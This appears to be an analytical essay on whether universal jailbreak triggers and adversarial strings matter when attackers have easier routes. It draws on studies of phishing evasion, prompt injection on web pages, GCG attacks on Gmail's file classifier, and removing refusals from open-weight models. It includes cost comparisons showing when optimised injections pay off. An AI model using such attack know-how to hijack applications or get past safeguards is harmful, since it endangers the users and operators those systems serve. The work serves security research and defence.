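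In August 2025, the security company Aurascape reported a flaw in ChatGPT's agent mode. Aurascape says OpenAI confirmed it the same day and fixed it within two weeks. Both companies benefit if the fix looks quick, and the flaw did not involve a leaked trigger string.

Blocking one reported attack can also leave similar ones working. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes universal jailbreaks for hacking that AISI found in every round of testing before release. OpenAI blocked the attacks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

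Nobody seems to have published a systematic measurement of how long a leaked trigger keeps working on hosted models. Companies may patch a model without announcing it, so an outsider who first tries a string months after its publication can't tell whether it ever worked, or when it stopped. Researchers could track this by sending the same string every day from the date of publication, but they would still need to distinguish a deliberate block from an unrelated model update.

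Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Its developer can publish a safer version, but a trigger keeps working on the old copies until their operators replace them or add filters. This persistence matters most to an outsider who plants text for other people's systems to read. People who run their own copies can remove the model's refusals with further training, so they have much less need for a trigger.

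| | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| String posted publicly | The company can find it and block it for every user at once | It keeps working on old copies, though each operator can block it |
| String kept private | It lasts until the company notices it or a model update breaks it | It can last as long as people use the old copies, because operators may never learn of it |

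## Do easier routes to the same harm make universal triggers irrelevant?

People who can remove a model's refusals don't need a trigger to get past them. Some security researchers make a similar point about adversarial attacks in general. Applied to universal triggers, their argument runs:

1. Attackers choose the cheapest means that is adequate for their goal.
2. For the harms people worry about, there are adequate means that cost less than a universal trigger.
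3. So universal triggers add little risk.

Whether an attack is adequate matters as much as whether it is the cheapest. Suppose one attack costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, while another costs $5 and succeeds 60% of the time. If a success is worth $8, the cheap attack gains $0.60 per attempt on average and the expensive one loses $0.20. If a success is worth $20, the cheap attack gains $3 and the expensive one gains $7. An attacker with a valuable target may therefore prefer the expensive attack. The argument that easier routes make triggers irrelevant also assumes that the cheap routes will stay available and that triggers matter only if attackers use them.

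### Knocking over the stop sign

The best-known version of the argument is about self-driving cars. In many papers on defences, an attacker makes small changes to a stop sign so that a car's software misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues ask why someone who wants a crash would go to this trouble. Designing the changes takes effort and expertise in machine learning, and they may not work on the car's own model. Anyone can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Removing the sign also works from any angle and in any light.

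Wind blows signs over too, so car makers already have to build cars that can cope with a missing sign. Training the software to resist small changes to signs would not help with missing ones.

Gilmer and colleagues apply the same test to face recognition at a guarded entrance. An attacker would rather have a good disguise that also fools the guard than specially patterned glasses that fool only the camera. They call their scenarios sketches, and they didn't measure how much effort any of these attacks takes or study records of crimes. The stop-sign comparison hardly needs measurement because the difference in effort is so large, but other comparisons are much closer.

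The example also depends on the attacker being able to cause the harm without fooling the model. Someone who wants abusive text can write it themselves, but someone who wants a company's assistant to forward a private file usually needs the assistant to act, unless they can break into the company some other way. That attacker has to choose between texts that might make the assistant act, and the simplest may not be the most reliable.

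### What attackers have been caught doing

Some evidence suggests that real attackers prefer simple methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients.

They also obtained data from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which were left to human experts. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small number of the others, the researchers found tricks that attackers had known for decades. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) drew on 100 evasive pages from that month, made with methods such as blurring a logo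 or adding a background pattern.

These cases are good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses optimised ones. If an attacker stops optimising as soon as the detector's classification changes, the page will probably have a borderline score and be among the 9,000. But a page optimised until the detector rates it harmless with high confidence would not be in that set. The sample was also small. Even if the researchers had checked 100 random pages and could recognise every optimised one, finding none would be compatible with a true share of up to 3%, or 270 of the 9,000 pages.

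Poor detection may therefore explain part of the lack of reports, which weakens the evidence that attackers choose the easiest method. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, even though no one can prove it yet. A string of nonsense words should be easier to notice in a log than a slightly altered image, so the lack of reports is stronger evidence that attackers don't use gibberish triggers than that they don't use fluent ones.

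Later papers repeat the claim but add little evidence for it. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) are both about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. The 2026 paper gives good reasons why gradient attacks are impractical there. For example, outsiders have neither the detector's weights nor a way to query it. But both papers cite Apruzzese and colleagues for what real attackers do, and the cases in that work are older than GCG and ChatGPT.

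Apruzzese and colleagues also explain why fooling a model may be only a small part of an attacker's job. Facebook's spam detector, for example, has four layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, such as those that rely on sending many test messages. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system doesn't respond immediately, so spammers may not know what stopped them or whether a model was involved.

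In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing. The number of queries was therefore a poor measure of how long the work took.

Research papers rarely measure how much work an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks and defences of this kind at the leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour. It is often plausible that simple methods take less money and labour, but this literature provides few figures to test that claim.

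They also quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thinks computing an adversarial example takes few resources compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks "with no obvious watermarks". A universal trigger is a poor tool by this standard, because a string that appears in every message is an obvious watermark.

### How many systems can an attacker reach?

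Attackers may also avoid gradients because they rarely have the model weights needed to compute them. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could see or change in their systems. Only 4.1% described a system that gave outsiders both the model and a way to submit inputs, while 34.6% described one open to evasion attacks that don't require the model.

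Many of these systems strictly limited the number of queries. About 16% of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries, and a similar share set no limit. Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with 11 published black-box attacks, only two of which needed fewer than 100 queries. An attacker who can't send many queries has more reason to use a finished attack from elsewhere.

Another 7.4% of respondents let outsiders submit inputs but not see the outputs. An outsider who plants text on a web page is in the same position, and has to guess a string or build one on a surrogate model. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on transfer partly for this reason. The experiments on chatbots showed that a transferred trigger may be little better than a guess.

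The survey relied on people's reports about their own systems, and about a quarter of them didn't answer at least one of the relevant questions. The researchers also didn't recruit people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The figures are therefore a poor guide to applications built on commercial language models, which typically accept text from many outside sources.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should manage these risks outside the model. Hardening a model against attacks can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation in training, and it usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy lost by hardening. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools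 the ordinary model, that the hardened one makes errors on attacks no more often than on other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. Leaving aside the cost of training, hardening is then worthwhile only if

$$z < Ap$$

If the model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, hardening that lowers accuracy by more than 0.95 percentage points, to below 94.05%, would do more harm than good.

The result changes completely if successful attacks cost more than ordinary errors. Let $c_a$ be the cost of an error caused by an attack and $c_n$ the cost of any other error. The same reasoning then gives

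$$z < \frac{c_a\,pA}{c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p}$$

If an attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, hardening is worthwhile even if it lowers accuracy by up to 47 points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the harm from different errors can vary by orders of magnitude. For example, a bank may recover money it lent to the wrong person by mistake, but a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. Their case for leaving models unhardened is therefore much stronger for a film-review classifier than for an agent that controls a bank account.

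Raff and colleagues instead propose measures such as requiring a credit card to sign up, retraining the model regularly so that old attacks stop working, and checking a random sample of its decisions by hand. Several of these would also work against a shared trigger. But they still recommend hardening the model where attackers can get a copy of it, because someone has stolen it or the company ships it in a product. This exception covers every language model whose weights anyone can download.

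### Comparing the routes for three goals

Whether an easier method would work well enough depends on what the attacker wants. The table compares the main alternatives for three goals discussed in earlier sections.

| Goal and easier route | Cost and skill | Reliability | What a universal trigger would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden information: search engine | Minutes, ordinary reading skills | Good for published facts, poor for help with a particular problem | Nothing, if the answer is public |
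| Forbidden information: open-weight model with its refusals removed | Free to download, but large models need expensive hardware; one skilled person can do the training for everyone | As good as the model's own knowledge | Access to a better closed model, if the trigger transfers |
| Forbidden information: handwritten jailbreak | Minutes to many hours, plus patience | Depends on how well the developer guards the topic | Less rewording for people with many questions |
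| Changed filter decision: rewording or altering the look | Little money, some knowledge of the trade | Can pass a commercial detector, but people may notice | Less work per message, but an identical string in each one |
| Hijacked application: plain-language injection | Almost nothing | From below 1% to above 80% in the tests described earlier | Sometimes a higher success rate and more exact output |

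An open-weight model with its refusals removed is a strong substitute for a universal trigger when the goal is to get forbidden information, and no company can block its user. Edwards and Emberson at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Someone who can wait that long may therefore get similar help without attacking a closed model.

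Because of this lag, the argument is weaker when a new closed model is the first that can help with some dangerous task. There is no adequate open substitute until another developer catches up, and open models may lag further behind in that particular skill than they do in general. People who want help with that task have no easier adequate route, so they have a reason to attack the closed model, though not necessarily with a universal trigger.

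Handwritten jailbreaks compete with triggers even there. By the figures given earlier, people need from ten minutes to about a day to find one, depending on the topic and the safeguards. A GCG search on the surrogate model alone can take as long, and the resulting string may not transfer. A fixed string would help people who have many questions but lack the patience or skill to write a jailbreak, but they could also copy a handwritten one.

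### Fooling the filter and the person behind it

A phishing page has to fool its reader as well as the detector, so a simple trick that gets past the detector can still fail. Yuan and colleagues tested this in two studies with 470 participants in total. They told participants the study was about phishing and showed each of them 15 pages, some genuine and some fake. The fake pages were ordinary phishing pages in one study and pages that had evaded a detector in the other.

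People recognised the real evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages. The researchers also made four kinds of evasive page themselves. Three of these, including one with a changed background, deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing, but people noticed typing errors much more easily. So real attackers' tricks take little effort but appear to lose them some victims. A visible trigger made of strange words might lose them even more, although an attacker could put it where people won't see it on the page.

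Participants knew they were looking for phishing, so they were probably more alert than people at home. The study is therefore better evidence of which tricks are easier to notice than of how many people would fall for them.

A universal trigger can also be the easy route. Raff and colleagues describe a flaw in Cylance, an antivirus product with a machine-learning detector and a list of trusted software meant to prevent false alarms. People could take the product apart to find the features that the list relied on, then insert the matching text into a malicious file to make the detector classify it as harmless. This comes close to a universal trigger because the added text came from the list rather than the particular file.

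Security researchers reported the flaw to the company, so the case doesn't prove that criminals used it. But exploiting it resembles the "good word" attack on spam filters, in which a spammer adds words typical of honest mail. Wallace and colleagues likewise found that counting words was enough to find triggers for SNLI models. Where a model relies on such telltale features, the existence of easier routes is a reason to doubt that attackers would use optimisation, but hardly a reason to doubt that they would use fixed strings.

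### Plain instructions on the open web

The same distinction matters for hijacked applications. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports confirmed injections on thousands of web pages and hosts. Most came from a fairly small set of recurring templates, and the rest included many rare variants. Lin saw similar copying among the papers with hidden commands.

People who plant injections evidently like text they can reuse, but they can get it by copying a readable instruction, without the model's weights or an automated search. These counts support the claim that attackers use easy methods, and they also show that attackers want universal text.

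The number of pages doesn't show how many applications followed the instructions. Researchers may also miss optimised strings, because an injection is easiest to recognise when it reads like an instruction. So the counts are better evidence that plain injections are common than that optimised ones are rare.

A plain instruction is adequate only if it works often enough. On Qwen-2, the handwritten instruction that Liang and colleagues tried succeeded 11.8% of the time, while their optimised trigger succeeded 67.8% of the time. If each success were worth $1 and the search for the trigger cost $10, the extra successes would pay for the search after 18 inputs. If better wording raised the handwritten instruction's success rate to 60%, it would take 129 inputs.

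When the target was exact JSON, however, this advantage disappeared on some related models, and a plain instruction can already be reliable for a simple task. Searching for a trigger is most likely to be worthwhile when the attacker needs exact output from a known model that often fails to follow plain instructions.

### A mail filter where gradients may be the easier route

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) looked for a real system that an attacker would have good reason to attack with gradients. They chose Gmail, which uses a model called Magika to identify attachments by type and send them to suitable scanners. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, a scanner that isn't designed for PDFs may let malware through.

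Google had published Magika, and the version in Gmail used the same weights. The team adapted GCG to change bytes in parts of a file that don't affect how the file works, such as comments. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time in tests on seven common file types.

With Google's permission, they then sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to another of their own accounts, and it arrived. They had chosen a file that common antivirus programs didn't recognise. They also had to remove its ".pdf" ending, because Gmail appears to send files with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. A file without an ending may not open on the victim's computer, although this one did on a version of Linux.

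Nasr and colleagues accept that attackers have very rarely used gradients to harm real systems. The usual reason is that easier methods exist, but they argue that this doesn't apply to Gmail. Malware authors normally have to disguise what a file does, which Nasr and colleagues describe as laborious. By contrast, Raff and colleagues say that cheap, ready-made "packing" tools hide malware from all modern antivirus programs. Neither team measured how long the work takes, so it is unclear which method would have been easier against Gmail.

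Researchers carried out this attack with permission, so it doesn't contradict the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients. It does challenge the claim that an easier method that works well enough is always available, especially when a company publishes the exact model it uses. But it gives little reason to use universal triggers, because the team computed new changes for each file, and a malware author, who has the file, can do the same.

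The attack worked much better when the team had the exact weights. When they built it on one copy of the model and tried it on another trained from a different random start, changing ten bytes worked only 35% of the time, compared with 90% on the original. Building it on several copies at once helped considerably. The team and Google then developed a version that scrambles the input with a secret key before the model reads it. Against this version, even an attacker with many substitute models had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, so Google could make the gradient route much harder with little extra computation.

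### When the simple routes close

Defenders also know which attacks are easy. Apruzzese and colleagues expect them to deal with the most likely threats first, as Facebook does with the early layers of its spam detector, so an easier route that exists today may be gone next year. In AISI's tests, for example, the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose steeply. As handwritten attacks take longer, automated search becomes more attractive, even if the search itself gets no easier.

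Some defences stop handwritten attacks but not triggers. In the 2023 experiment described earlier, training a model on handwritten attack prompts had almost no effect on how well GCG suffixes worked. Other defences, such as output classifiers and agents that ask for permission, work against both. Blocking the easier routes therefore makes triggers more important only when the defence depends on recognising or resisting readable instructions.

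Automation also changes who finds a route easy. Nasr and colleagues note that malware authors and experts in adversarial machine learning usually have different skills, so they expect one person to write the malware and a separate step to make it evasive. If an expert turns that step into a tool, the malware author no longer needs the expertise. A chatbot user who copies a finished trigger doesn't need it either. For these people, simpler methods may not take less effort.

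However, people can copy handwritten jailbreaks and injection templates as easily as universal triggers. Automation helps most when defenders keep blocking old attacks, because software can rerun a search while a person has to think of a new attack each time. In that situation, a search that needs little compute and keeps producing new strings is more useful to an attacker than a single universal trigger.

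Another objection grants that attackers will choose easier methods, but holds that triggers still matter because developers can use them to find faults before anyone exploits them. The Gmail study is a good example. Whether or not a criminal would ever have computed those 13 bytes, Google learned from the attack that its malware scanning depended on a model that was easy to fool, and replaced it.
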